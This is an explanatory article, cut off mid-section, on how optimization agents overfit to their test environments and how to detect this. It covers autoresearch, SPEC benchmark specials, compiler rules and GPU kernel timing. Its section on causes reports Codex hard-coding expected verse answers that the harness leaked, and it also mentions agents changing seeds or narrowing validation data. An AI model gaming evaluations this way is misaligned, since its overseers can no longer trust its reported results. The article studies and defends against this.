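# How long-running optimization agents overfit to their test environment, and how to detect it

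## What it means for an optimization agent to overfit to its test environment

An optimization agent is an AI system that repeatedly changes a program, a model or a configuration, measures a score, and keeps the changes that improve the score. Engineers use them to make software faster, train better models and tune the settings of both. A run can last hours or weeks and include hundreds of attempts, usually with nobody watching. At the end, the engineer has a changed program and a better score, and has to judge whether the program will also be better in actual use.

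An optimization agent's score comes from a test environment, which is everything present during the measurement: the hardware, the software versions, the input data, the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), the time limit and the measuring code. A model overfits when it fits accidents of the data it learned from and then does worse on new data. An optimization agent can similarly overfit to any part of its test environment. Environment-specific overfitting occurs when an improvement is real in the test environment but shrinks, vanishes or reverses in the environments where the result has to work.

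### The agent loop

In every run of this kind, the agent repeatedly proposes a change, runs the changed program, reads the score, and keeps or discards the change. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small public version of this loop that many people have since copied. It splits the work into three files. The agent may change anything in the file that holds a small language model and its training procedure, but may not touch the file that holds the data preparation and evaluation code. The third file is a page of instructions that a human writes. Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes and then measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode one byte of text it did not train on, so a lower score is better. The agent can run about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred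 in a night.

Such loops do find real improvements. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 useful changes. When Karpathy applied them to a larger model, it trained 11% faster.

However, the five-minute limit makes the winning model depend on the speed of the graphics processor (GPU). Training adjusts a model in small steps. A faster GPU completes more steps in five minutes, and a larger model needs more time for each step. Karpathy acknowledges that the loop finds the best model for the user's own platform in that time budget, and that users cannot compare their results with results from other hardware.

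Other people's runs support this. In an overnight run of 40 experiments, described in an article that O'Reilly published, the largest improvement came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes per step, because that left time for more steps. Red Hat (2026) ran an agent for more than 20 hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU with a similar result, and the extra steps consistently beat larger models. The larger models might well have won if each training run had been longer. *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset* (2026) tested the effect of the time limit on networks that learn to imitate physics simulations. When the limit for each training run rose from 12 hours to 36, the search picked a model that needed substantially more compute and a gentler training schedule.

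The most direct evidence about hardware comes from the SkyPilot team, which makes an open-source tool for launching computing jobs. The team had an agent run about 910 autoresearch experiments in eight hours on 16 GPUs, 13 of them H100s and three of them newer H200s. A training step took about 283 milliseconds on the H100 and 263 on the H200, so the H200 completed about 8% more steps in the same time (the agent estimated 9%). Identical code scored about 0.005 bits per byte better on the H200. By comparison, the whole search improved the score by 0.029, with only 0.003 of that coming after the first 420 experiments. Some of that 0.003 may come from a change of chip, since the team reports the score at experiment 560 as an H200 result.

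The order of the candidates also changed between chips. A constant bonus for one chip would do no harm, because it would leave that order the same. But for the setting that controls how far the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) falls by the end of training, a value of 0.03 sometimes beat 0.05 on the H100 and consistently lost to it on the H200. An agent with only an H100 could have kept 0.03 based on accurate measurements, even though it is the worse setting on the H200.

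### Two evaluators and the gap between them

To detect this kind of thing one needs a second measurement that the agent did not optimize. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, build it into the definition of the task, which they write as

$$\mathcal{P} = (\mathcal{M}_0, \mathcal{O}, \mathcal{E}_{\text{dev}}, \mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}).$$

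Here $\mathcal{M}_0$ is the starting material, typically a codebase, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the objective. The two evaluators measure the same objective on different evidence. The agent may query $\mathcal{E}_{\text{dev}}$ as often as it likes during the search. It may not use $\mathcal{E}_{\text{test}}$ to decide what to try. The data or workloads behind the first evaluator are the search set, and those behind the second are the hold-out. If $S_{\text{dev}}$ and $S_{\text{test}}$ are the two scores, with larger values better, then the generalization gap of a final result $\mathcal{M}^{\star}$ is

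$$S_{\text{dev}}(\mathcal{M}^{\star}) - S_{\text{test}}(\mathcal{M}^{\star}).$$

A candidate that raises only the first score has not solved the task.

The difference between the final search and held-out scores can mislead when one set is harder than the other. Jin and colleagues asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to improve an agent scaffold, the code around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They scored the scaffold by the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs. The score rose from 58.33% to 75.00% on the 36 search tasks, a gain of 16.67 points or six tasks. On the 53 held-out tasks it rose from 69.81% to 71.70%, a gain of 1.89 points or one task. Despite this difference in gains, the final scores were only 3.3 points apart because the held-out tasks were easier to begin with.

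Where the two sets differ in difficulty, it is better to subtract one gain from the other. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the gap as the gain inside the loop minus the gain on a separate audit. They ran autoresearch-style loops on four language-model tasks. After 300 iterations, the gains inside the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times the audited gains. On the instruction-tuning task, the gap more than tripled between iterations 60 and 300.

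Not all of that is overfitting, because the audits used different benchmarks from the loop, and even a sound improvement shrinks somewhat on a different benchmark. A control in the same study gives a rough estimate of how much. In this control, the loop drew its edits at random from a fixed pool, so proposals could not respond to earlier scores. On the pretraining task, the control gained 0.073 nats per token (a measure of prediction error) inside the loop, and 78% of that gain remained in the audit. The agent gained 0.142, and 41% remained. Both audited gains were therefore just under 0.06, so the agent's large lead inside the loop had almost disappeared. On the other three tasks, the agent kept a modest lead in the audit.

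A second evaluator can reveal dependence only on the properties it varies. Jin and colleagues included autoresearch among their tasks and used two new random seeds as the hold-out. Claude Code cut the loss from 1.096 to 1.033 on the search seed and from 1.098 to 1.033 on the new ones, so there was no gap. He and colleagues' pretraining task also followed the autoresearch setup, but their audit used new text, and less than half of the gain remained. SkyPilot changed the GPU, and some of the rankings changed. These runs differ in agent and length, so the comparison is loose. Still, a hold-out result means little without knowing what the hold-out changed. A held-out environment is a hold-out that changes a property of the test environment itself, such as the machine or the source of the inputs.

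### Thompson's evolved circuit

The first clear case dates from 1996 and did not involve a language model. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit, and scored every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulation. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the task, which was to tell two tones apart. The output should hold steady at one voltage when the input was a 1 kHz square wave, and at another when it was a 10 kHz wave.

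The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used a 10×10 corner of a 64×64 grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure. He provided no outside components and no clock. A clock would have made the task trivial, because the circuit could have used it to time the input. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, and the circuit had to distinguish periods about five orders of magnitude longer, which many people thought impossible.

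The algorithm kept a population of 50 configurations. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two frequencies. The best configuration passed unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm made the others by recombining and mutating the better-ranked ones. No configuration in the first population could do the task; the top scorer put out a constant 5 volts, and its score came from noise. By generation 220, the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which were gone by about generation 4,100. The run lasted 5,000 generations and took two to three weeks, for a total of about 250,000 tests on the same hundred cells.

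Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. He first traced every path that could possibly lead to the output and ruled out the cells that lay on none of them. A program then froze cells at constant values, one after another, and undid each freeze that lowered the score. Only 32 cells turned out to be necessary, and some of them were cells that the tracing had ruled out. Freezing these unconnected cells usually did slight damage, such as stray pulses or a short delay, but freezing the logic function of one cell degraded the circuit severely, even though that function's output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. These are not part of the chip's logical design, but they were present in all 250,000 tests.

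To see whether the design would work elsewhere, Thompson loaded the final population into a completely different 10×10 region of the same chip. The configuration that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When the new population was moved back to the original region, the score of its best member dropped in the same way. The 1996 paper reports these tests on only one chip.

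The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip's case stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C during the run, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. The output dropped briefly during the 10 kHz tone when the chip was hot, and jumped during the 1 kHz tone when it was cold. The circuit's only time reference was the electrical behaviour of its own parts, which shifts with temperature.

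The circuit worked across the ten-degree range over which the laboratory's temperature happened to vary during the search, but it was imperfect at both temperatures outside that range. Thompson therefore proposed scoring future candidates on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, but acknowledged that this might not work.

### Four reasons for a rising score

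A better score can mean four quite different things. Suppose a team asks an agent to speed up a program that resizes photographs.

The agent finds that the program copies every image twice, so it removes one of the copies. This is a general improvement because the program now runs faster on any machine with any photograph.

Next, the agent cuts each image into tiles that exactly fill the test machine's fast cache memory. The new version would be slower than the old one on a laptop, but the team will only run it on its forty identical servers. This is intended specialization, which means deliberately fitting a program to one machine or workload because it will only be used there.

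The same edit would be environment-specific overfitting if a team shipped the program to customers with all sorts of computers. Many of those computers have smaller caches, and the update would make things worse for their owners.

Finally, the agent makes the program report that it has finished while the resizing continues in the background. The measured time falls because the clock stops early, but users don't get their photographs any sooner. This is a measurement exploit, a higher score produced by measuring code that records the wrong thing, with no real improvement anywhere.

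The second and third cases involve the same code and the same measurements, but differ in where the program will run. That depends on the team's plans, so benchmarking can't reveal it. For example, autoresearch's loop finds the best model for the user's own platform, which Karpathy counts as an advantage. It is an advantage for someone who will train on the same GPU, but a defect for someone who wants to learn how to train models in general.

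Measurement exploits need a different check. Fresh photographs would not expose the early finish, because the same faulty clock would time them too. Someone has to repair the test harness, the code that runs a candidate, checks that it is correct and computes its score. Thompson also had this problem with circuits that just connected the input to the output. They received a small score because of slight frequency-dependent effects in the component that averaged the voltage, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson recalibrated the score so that these circuits received zero.

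An agent's score can reflect both real improvement and overfitting. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes two coding agents that each wrote programs to identify which verses of the Quran a person had recited, using a noisy speech-recognition transcript. None of the 258 recordings were held out in the first study. Claude Code's three runs ended with an average error score of 0.078. OpenAI's Codex reached 0.007, but its three programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, and one program checked for a particular garbled transcript and returned the answer for it. Askarbekuly and colleagues call this specification gaming. By the definitions used here, it is also extreme overfitting, because the hard-coded answers work only for those recordings.

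A second study included a hold-out set, which both agents were told about. Its error reports left out the expected answers, and its runs were isolated from one another. The hard-coded answers disappeared, but in Codex's two best runs, the error was still about ten times higher on the hold-out than on the search set, at roughly 0.08 against 0.008. Even so, Codex's programs were more accurate than Claude Code's at identifying and splitting the verses in held-out recordings, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. A large generalization gap is a reason to distrust the search-set score, but it does not show that the program is bad.

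### Why the agent's own measurements do not reveal it

The measured gain from any change can be treated as the sum of three parts: a gain that would appear in every environment, a gain specific to the test environment, and random noise. The agent observes only the total. For example, one change might make a program 2% faster everywhere, while another makes it 1% slower everywhere but gains 4% from a quirk of the test machine. Ignoring noise, the measured gains are 2% and 3%, so the agent chooses the second change, which will slow the program down for everybody else.

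Repeating the measurement deals with the noise and leaves the quirk untouched, because the quirk is the same every time. A careful engineer who runs each candidate fifty times ends up more confident in the wrong number. Selection makes things worse. Even if environment-specific effects are as often bad as good among the agent's proposals, the loop keeps the changes whose total is high, and so the good ones pile up in what it keeps. (Noise piles up in the same way. This is selection bias, the upward error in the best score of many.)

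An agent can overfit without intending to cheat. Thompson's algorithm shuffled bits and had no intentions. Language-model agents have more ways to reach a high score, and *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) lists changing the seed and narrowing the validation data among the known ones. But they too can overfit just by trying changes and keeping those that raise the score. Askarbekuly and colleagues' instructions didn't forbid writing answers into the code. Their harness printed the expected verse numbers after every miss, and Codex used those numbers in its code.

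Sometimes nobody knows the incidental property exists. In the overnight run that O'Reilly published, a linter, a tool that tidies code automatically, was active on the rented machine. Each time the agent saved its file, the linter changed one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 before the experiment started. The agent checked its edits through version control, which did not show the change, and the scores were all plausible. The agent kept proposing ideas for about four hours, until the human noticed that the scores had stopped improving and read the logs. Anyone who ran the agent's version on a machine without that linter would have trained at 0.5, a value that none of those later experiments had used.

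## Deciding what an improvement must carry over to, with lessons from compilers

Before starting a run, the engineer should write down where the gain has to hold. An engineer who waits for the results may find that the gain has vanished on a second machine, and can then easily decide that the second machine never mattered.

### An inventory of the test environment

The inventory lists each property of the test environment, along with its value during the run, its range in actual use, and a test that would vary it.

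Suppose a company wants an agent to speed up the parser that turns its customers' log files into structured records. The agent works on one server. Its search set is 200 files that one customer sent in March, and the test harness times ten seconds of parsing on an otherwise idle machine. The finished parser will run on all of the company's servers, for every customer.

| Property | During the run | In use | Test that would vary it |
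|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | One AMD server | AMD and Intel servers | Time the old and new parsers on an Intel server |
| Compiler and libraries | Current versions | An upgrade every six months | Rebuild both parsers with the next version |
| Input size | 1 to 3 MB | 1 KB to 2 GB | Time small, medium and very large files separately |
| Input values | English text, no errors | Any language, some damaged files | Add files in other scripts and files with errors |
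| Data source | One customer | About 300 customers | Hold back files from 20 other customers |
| Period | March | Every month, with new log formats | Use files from later months |
| Random seed | One fixed seed for the parser's hash table | A new seed at every start | Repeat with 20 new seeds |
| Load | Idle machine | Up to 16 parsers at once | Run 16 copies together |
| Time limit | Ten seconds | Weeks without a restart | Run for a day, recording speed and memory use |

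The last two rows are easy to overlook. A parser that fills the processor's shared cache can be very fast when it runs alone but slow when 16 copies compete for that cache. A parser that stores every string it has seen might run faster for ten seconds but run out of memory after a week.

If the company owned only AMD servers, it could skip the Intel test. The processor should still be on the list, because anyone who later wants to use the parser elsewhere will need to know. Benchmark designers make similar choices. KernelBench-Verified, a benchmark for GPU programs, keeps its input shapes fixed, so its scores don't show how a program would perform on other shapes.

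Nobody can test every combination, since even two values for each of the nine properties would give 512 environments. It makes sense to start with the properties that vary most in use and those that the agent's changes could plausibly exploit. The inventory will also miss properties that nobody knows about, such as the linter that silently changed a learning rate in the overnight run described earlier. A trial on an ordinary production server with real traffic can catch some of these, because that setting differs from the test environment in many unlisted ways.

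### A hold-out reveals dependence only on what it changes

Suppose the agent makes two changes to the parser. The parser now reads each file into a fixed 4 MB buffer, with a slow workaround for larger files, and it has a built-in table of this customer's 50 most common field names. Both changes speed up parsing of the search files. The engineer then times the new parser on another 100 files from the same customer and month, and finds the full speedup there too.

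Those 100 files are a proper hold-out, and they rule out that the parser works well only on the 200 files in the search set. But they can't reveal either problem, because they are all under 4 MB and use the same field names. Testing on files from other customers would expose the problem with the table, and testing on large files would expose the one with the buffer.

The hold-outs in the autoresearch runs had the same limitation, and a formula makes it precise. Let $G(e)$ be the gain in environment $e = (e_1, \dots, e_9)$, where each $e_i$ is one property from the inventory. If a hold-out environment $e'$ differs from $e$ only in property $j$, then any part of the gain that depends only on the other eight properties is the same in both, and cancels out of

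$$G(e) - G(e').$$

A difference of zero is therefore evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on property $j$, but not that it is independent of the other properties. A hold-out that changes several properties at once can reveal dependence on any of them, but it won't show which one is responsible, and opposite effects can cancel out.

### SPEC and the benchmark special

Compiler developers have dealt with this problem for decades. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and rewrites the program to make it run faster. Its developers can test it on only a small fraction of the programs that customers will compile. They also have a strong reason to do well on a few benchmark programs, because good scores help sell computers.

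Many of those scores come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that supplies test programs as source code. One program from its 2000 suite, *179.art*, uses a neural network to look for a helicopter and an airplane in a thermal image. Sun Microsystems, which made both computers and compilers, made this program run 12 times as fast, according to *The benchmarkpocalypse*, a 2026 essay on misleading performance claims. *Sun breaks another SPEC benchmark* (McCalpin, 2003) gives a lower figure of 7.1 times on early 900 MHz Sun systems. McCalpin worked on processors at IBM, a Sun competitor.

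The "art hack" turns an array of structures into a structure of arrays, as pinskia (2007) explained on the GCC compiler's bug tracker. This stores all the values of one field together in memory, instead of all the fields of one record, so a loop that needs only that field no longer has to load the others. By 2007, Sun's and Intel's compilers could do this, and pinskia thought IBM's could too. That might mean that the method is useful in many programs, or just that every vendor wanted a better score on the 179.art benchmark.

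Sun also made 171.swim, another program in the suite, 4.6 times as fast. The program simulates shallow water on a square grid and spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. McCalpin, who had co-written a report on a technique called time skewing, concluded that Sun's compiler was probably using it. Time skewing reorders the calculation so that the processor can carry out many time steps for each pass through memory, and the answers are still correct. But 171.swim spreads each step over three subroutines with awkward special cases at the edges, and the compiler has to recognize this structure before it can apply the technique. McCalpin expected the optimization to be very brittle, and thought that a more realistic grid or more realistic physics would almost certainly prevent the compiler from applying it.

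The overall score was the geometric mean of 14 programs' results. McCalpin calculated that the two optimizations together raised it by

$$(7.1 \times 4.6)^{1/14} - 1 \approx 28\%,$$

even if the other 12 programs ran no faster.

Both programs really did finish sooner with correct results, so these were not measurement exploits. The compilers had been fitted to the source code of the test programs, which SPEC does not normally allow vendors to change. That restriction can also lead to useful work. McCalpin described a benchmark loop that would have been easy to fix by hand in a customer's program. Since IBM couldn't change the benchmark, it had to extend its compiler to recognize when loops of that form could safely be reordered. This took far more work, but the compiler could then do the same for similar loops elsewhere.

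In its best-known ruling on this subject, in early 2024, SPEC considered how Intel's compiler handled 523.xalancbmk_r, a program that converts XML documents into other formats. It found that the compiler had used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to make a transformation with "narrow applicability". SPEC stopped publishing results that used the transformation, but left the old ones in its database with a note attached.

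More than 2,600 results received the note, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. The article cites an estimate by the news site Phoronix that the optimization could raise the overall integer score by about 9%. That score is the geometric mean of ten programs, so if the whole gain came from one program, that program ran about $1.09^{10} \approx 2.4$ times as fast.

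ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* also suggests this. It compares an older Intel chip, tested with the affected compiler, with a newer and faster chip with almost identical cores, tested with a later compiler that lacked the optimization. The newer chip scored higher on nine of the ten programs but clearly lower on 523.xalancbmk_r. The servers came from different manufacturers, but that is unlikely to explain a large loss on just one program.

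The ruling relied on SPEC's (2020) rule for its 2017 suites that an optimization must improve performance for a class of programs larger than the suites themselves. SPEC admitted that it is sometimes hard to tell whether an optimization meets this rule. McCalpin had already asked in 2003 how many variants of a program a compiler must handle before its optimization no longer counts as a "benchmark special".

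SPEC has written more specific criteria for its 2026 suites. An optimization counts as a benchmark special if the compiler recognizes a SPEC program by its name or path, contains pieces of its code or data, or depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark. A vendor can show that an optimization is legitimate by switching it on and off in an independently written, real-world program. The median of ten runs must improve by more than 1.75%. If the evidence conflicts or neither side has any, SPEC considers other indications, such as whether the "magic numbers" in the optimization would also be close to the best values for some real program.

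A team can use the same tests on an agent's work. It can switch off each change the agent kept, measure the effect on a program that somebody else wrote, and ask where every unexplained constant came from. But the 1.75% threshold is so low that an optimization would pass if it gained 140% on the benchmark and 2% on one other program. To learn what its users will gain, a team should look at the size of the gain on the other program.

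### New inputs for the same programs

A compiler can also fit a program's input data. For 523.xalancbmk_r, SPEC supplies one training input, which compilers can use to learn how the program behaves, and another input for the official score. *The 523.xalancbmk_r Benchmark (June 2016 Development Kit)* (Colp, Amaral and colleagues, 2018) adds five more. Some sort a large XML file or search it for patterns, and another runs 18 queries on auction data. The source code stays the same, so the new inputs are a hold-out for input size and values.

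The program did very different work on different inputs. On the official scored input, it spent 59% of its time in one function that destroys cached strings. That function took about 2% of the time on the training input and almost none on three of the new inputs. The program spent 63% of its time finding the children of XML nodes on the pattern-matching input, and 59% copying memory on another input.

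This puts a limit on how far some optimizations can carry over. If a function takes a fraction $f$ of the running time, then even making it infinitely fast gives a speedup of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-f}.$$

For the string function, the limit is about 2.4× on the official input, 1.02× on the training input, and 1× on the three new inputs that never use it. An agent that had only the official input would have every reason to concentrate on that function. (SPEC's note does not describe what Intel's compiler changed, so it may have been something else.)

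Changing the input even changed which compiler looked better. At the most aggressive optimization setting, code compiled with LLVM processed the official input in a fraction of the time GCC's code took. On the training input, LLVM's code did worse, with nearly 80 times as many cache misses as GCC's.

Larger experiments are more encouraging about tuning on a small number of inputs. Compilers have dozens of options, and iterative optimization means trying many combinations on a program and keeping the fastest. Fursin, Cavazos and colleagues (2007) checked the results on 20 data sets per program. Most programs behaved consistently across data sets, although the differences could grow considerably when many optimizations were active.

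In 2010, researchers repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 32 programs and 1,000 data sets for each. For every program, at least one combination of options achieved 86% or more of the best possible speedup across all the data sets with Intel's compiler, and 83% or more with GCC. Programs compiled with these combinations ran up to 1.71 times as fast as at the highest standard optimization level with Intel's compiler, and up to 2.23 times as fast with GCC. The best combination differed from program to program.

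So for these programs, it was reasonable to specialize to the program and unnecessary to specialize to the data. But the researchers found the robust combinations by comparing results across data sets. Somebody who tunes on one data set may pick a combination that is slightly better there and much worse elsewhere. It is safer to score each candidate on several varied data sets and look at its worst result as well as its average.

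### Compiler rules written by an agent

When an agent tunes compiler options for one program, it affects only that program, but a rule inside the compiler affects every program compiled with it, so an improvement to the rule must carry over to much more. In *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote such rules for LLVM at Google.

Their main task was inlining, which means replacing a function call with a copy of the function's code. This avoids the overhead of the call and often allows further simplifications, but too many copies make the program larger and sometimes slower, so the compiler needs a rule for deciding which calls to inline.

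In Magellan, a language model writes the rule as ordinary C++ code and leaves the numerical thresholds open. The system rebuilds the compiler with the new rule, compiles a large program, and measures the result. In some experiments, a separate tuner then tries different threshold values. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system, receives the best score, selects promising rules, and asks the model for variants. Existing code in LLVM checks whether each inlining decision is legal, so a bad rule can make a program big or slow but can't make it incorrect.

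The first goal was to make programs smaller, and the search measured only one program, an internal search application. After a day and a half, the agent's rule made it 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. Adding the tuner improved this further. Chen and colleagues then tested the best rule on code that had not guided the search. It reduced size by between 5.75% and 5.95% on four monthly snapshots of the same application, and by an average of 8.79% on more than ten other production programs.

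The rule may have saved more on other programs because they had more to remove, not because it works better on unfamiliar code. A neural network that Google had trained for the same job about two years earlier saved 8.52% on those programs, which supports this explanation.

Three things may explain why this rule carried over so well. A program's size is the same every time one measures it, so the search could not favour a rule because of measurement noise. A large application also contains many function calls, each of which tests the rule. Finally, the rule strongly favours inlining functions that are called from only one place, which makes sense because it removes both the call and the separate copy of the function. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rule captures broad patterns instead of overfitting to particular benchmarks. Their tests, which varied the application and the date, support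 this for Google's own programs and its own version of LLVM, but did not include code written by other companies.

The evidence for the speed rule is much weaker. The agent had to make clang, LLVM's own C and C++ compiler, run faster. Speed measurements are noisy, and the tuner tried 40 sets of thresholds for each new rule. A search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at a rule that made clang 2.4% slower than the standard rule did, and a search with Gemini 3 Pro had not beaten the standard rule after about a week. Chen and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro the best rule from the Gemini 2.5 Pro search as a starting point, and the final rule made clang 0.61% faster than the standard rule did.

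The 0.61% gain is for clang itself, the program that guided the search. It is small, it is the best of a very large number of noisy measurements, and it comes with no result for a second program. The rule might really improve many programs, since it contains sensible ideas such as inlining more in frequently used code. But anyone considering it for another program should treat the 0.61% as a search-set score.

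Magellan's other tasks varied in the same way. One was to decide how to split a machine-learning model's computation across many chips. Chen and colleagues followed the rules of a public contest, searching on five public problems and evaluating on 20 private ones, and their result was comparable to the top entries. Another task was to choose the order in which the compiler assigns variables to the processor's registers. The search produced a rule that gives every variable the same priority, and on a large search workload this rule came within 0.15% of the standard one. A constant rule can't encode details of that workload, but it might still do badly on programs where the priorities matter.

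### The case for intended specialization

Anyone who runs one program on one kind of machine has good reason to tune for that combination. *AutoPass* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to choose and order LLVM's optimization steps separately for each program and machine. Programs ran 1.043 times as fast as with LLVM's standard high optimization level on an Intel desktop processor, and 1.117 times as fast on a small ARM board. The sequences of steps for the two chips resembled each other slightly less than either resembled the standard sequence. A single sequence for both chips would probably have lost some of the speedup.

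The safest way to specialize is to search where the program will run. *Iterative optimization for the data center* (2012) describes a system that does this by trying different combinations of compiler options on different servers while they work. A central machine collects the measurements and gradually moves towards the best combination. Because the measurements come from the real hardware and data, the improvement has to carry over to far fewer new conditions.

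Agents have also made specialization cheaper. *The benchmarkpocalypse* gives a first-hand example from Bing's search index, where a senior engineer had written several custom compilers, each for a different part of the system. Few companies could afford that kind of work. The piece argues that an agent in a loop now costs many orders of magnitude less, and describes an agent-built text-matching engine that was slower overall than the established one but faster for some uses. The overall comparison doesn't matter to a company with one of those uses.

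The main argument against specialization is that environments change. Li and colleagues warn about this in profile-guided optimization, where the compiler uses a record of earlier runs. If the inputs or the machine in those runs differ from production, the compiler can overfit and occasionally make the program slower. Cheap agents weaken this argument because a team can rerun the search after each change. But the team still has to notice the change and maintain a separate version for each environment.

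Whether specialization is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how often the environment changes and how quickly the team would notice. In the parser example, a table of one customer's field names could be a good idea if that customer supplies 90% of the files and rarely changes its format, but it would be a poor one if the company gains a new large customer every month.

In either case, other people need to know how much of the gain depends on specialization. SPEC has long handled this by requiring every result to include a "base" score, for which the tester compiles all the programs in a suite with one common set of options. The tester may add a "peak" score, with options chosen separately for each program. Both are legitimate, and a reader can compare them to see how much of the performance required individual tuning. A team could similarly report the gains from both a general and a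 specialized version of its program.

*Adversarial Benchmarking* (Böhme, 2026) proposes a "map of effectiveness", which describes the conditions under which one tool beats another. One example concerns fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding software unusual inputs. If a popular fuzzing benchmark had contained smaller programs, the fuzzer LibFuzzer would have beaten all the others.

An honest label for a specialized result can be a short version of such a map. It should state the baseline, the environment in which the gain holds, any environment where the result is known to be worse, and the important properties that nobody has varied. It should also name the changes that call for a new measurement. For the invented parser, it might read:

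> This version is 1.8× as fast as version 4.2 on our AMD servers for customer A's files up to 4 MB, with one parser running, but 20% slower on larger files. We have not tested it on Intel servers, on other customers' files or with several parsers running. It needs to be measured again after a compiler upgrade or a change in customer A's log format.

The company can also build part of the label into the program. If the parser first checks each file's size and passes any file over 4 MB to the old version, the larger files will no longer parse more slowly than they did before the change.

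## Measuring speed so that a reported gain is real, with lessons from GPU kernels

A reported speedup such as "1.8× as fast" is the old program's measured time divided by the new one's, so an error in either measurement changes the result. GPU kernels are useful for studying these errors because agents have written thousands of kernels and several teams have published what went wrong with their measurements.

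A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one step of a larger calculation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices or applying a function to every number in an array. A machine-learning model runs many kernels in succession, and most come ready-made from libraries such as PyTorch. Companies run the same kernels on thousands of GPUs, so even a speedup of a few percent is worth having. But a single run may last only a few millionths of a second, so small disturbances can easily change the measured time by more than the speedup does.

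### How to time a kernel

The CPU starts a kernel by placing it in a queue, then carries on without waiting for the GPU. A harness that reads the clock just before and after this call measures only the time taken to queue the kernel, however long the kernel runs. The harness therefore has to wait until the GPU has finished (synchronize). Harnesses for Nvidia GPUs usually use CUDA events, which are markers in the queue that record when the GPU reaches them.

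Very short kernels are hard to time. In NVIDIA's *Best Practices When Benchmarking CUDA Applications*, launching an empty kernel took 2.70 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 16%. If an agent cuts a kernel's GPU time from 3 microseconds to 1.5, a measurement that includes the launch falls from 5.7 to 4.2 microseconds, a speedup of 1.36× instead of 2×. For this reason, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) enlarged the inputs of many practice problems when they trained a language model to write kernels in *Kevin*.

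The first few runs are often slower than the rest because an idle GPU lowers its clock speed and the first run may have to load code and fill caches. Harnesses therefore discard some warm-up runs. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend AI chips, starts with heavy matrix multiplication to bring the chip to the clock speed it can sustain. *KernelFoundry* (2026) sets the amount of warm-up and the number of timed runs based on total time, so a fast kernel gets more runs than a slow one.

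Timing a kernel repeatedly can make it look faster than it would be in a real model. After one run, some of the inputs remain in the L2 cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, and the next run can read them from there. In a real model, other kernels have often overwritten the cache between runs. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a kernel benchmark from Nvidia, therefore overwrites 256 MB of GPU memory before every timed run to clear the cache. It also copies the inputs each time, as does *GPU Forecasters* (2026), so that a kernel that changes its own input can't affect the next run. But if the previous step of the model has just produced the inputs, they may well still be in the cache, and a team should time the kernel with them there.

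Even a warm GPU changes speed, because it lowers its clock when it gets too hot or draws too much power. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded about 1.6 GHz on an Nvidia B200 during large matrix multiplications and 1.94 GHz during a kernel that mostly moved data. Lin and colleagues lock the same type of GPU at 1.5 GHz. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it slows down arithmetic without slowing down memory, so a kernel that does extra arithmetic to avoid memory traffic may look slower in the test than it would be in use. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) instead leaves the clock unlocked, runs all the versions back to back on one GPU, and reports only the speed ratios between them.

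Finally, the harness has to combine the run times into one number. If nine runs take 1.0 milliseconds and an interruption slows the tenth to 3.0, the mean is 1.2 but the median is still 1.0. KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel problems, originally used the mean because its timings varied by less than 3%. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) found that timings did not reliably stay within that limit during long agent runs, and switched to the median.

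### Program layout

More runs do not help when the same disturbance affects every run. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues showed this in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), using two standard optimization levels of the GCC compiler, O2 and the more aggressive O3. They timed 12 C programs from SPEC's 2006 suite on nearly idle machines and varied two things that few people would expect to matter.

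Two details of the test setup reproducibly changed the measured speedup from O3, a compiler optimization level. The first was link order, the order in which a tool joins the separately compiled pieces of a program into one file. Across 33 link orders, the speedup for a program called perlbench ranged from about 0.92× to 1.10×, so O3 looked harmful with some orders and helpful with others. The second was the total size of the environment variables, which are text settings that the operating system passes to every program. Lengthening a variable that another program, lbm, never used moved its speedup between 0.88× and 1.09×.

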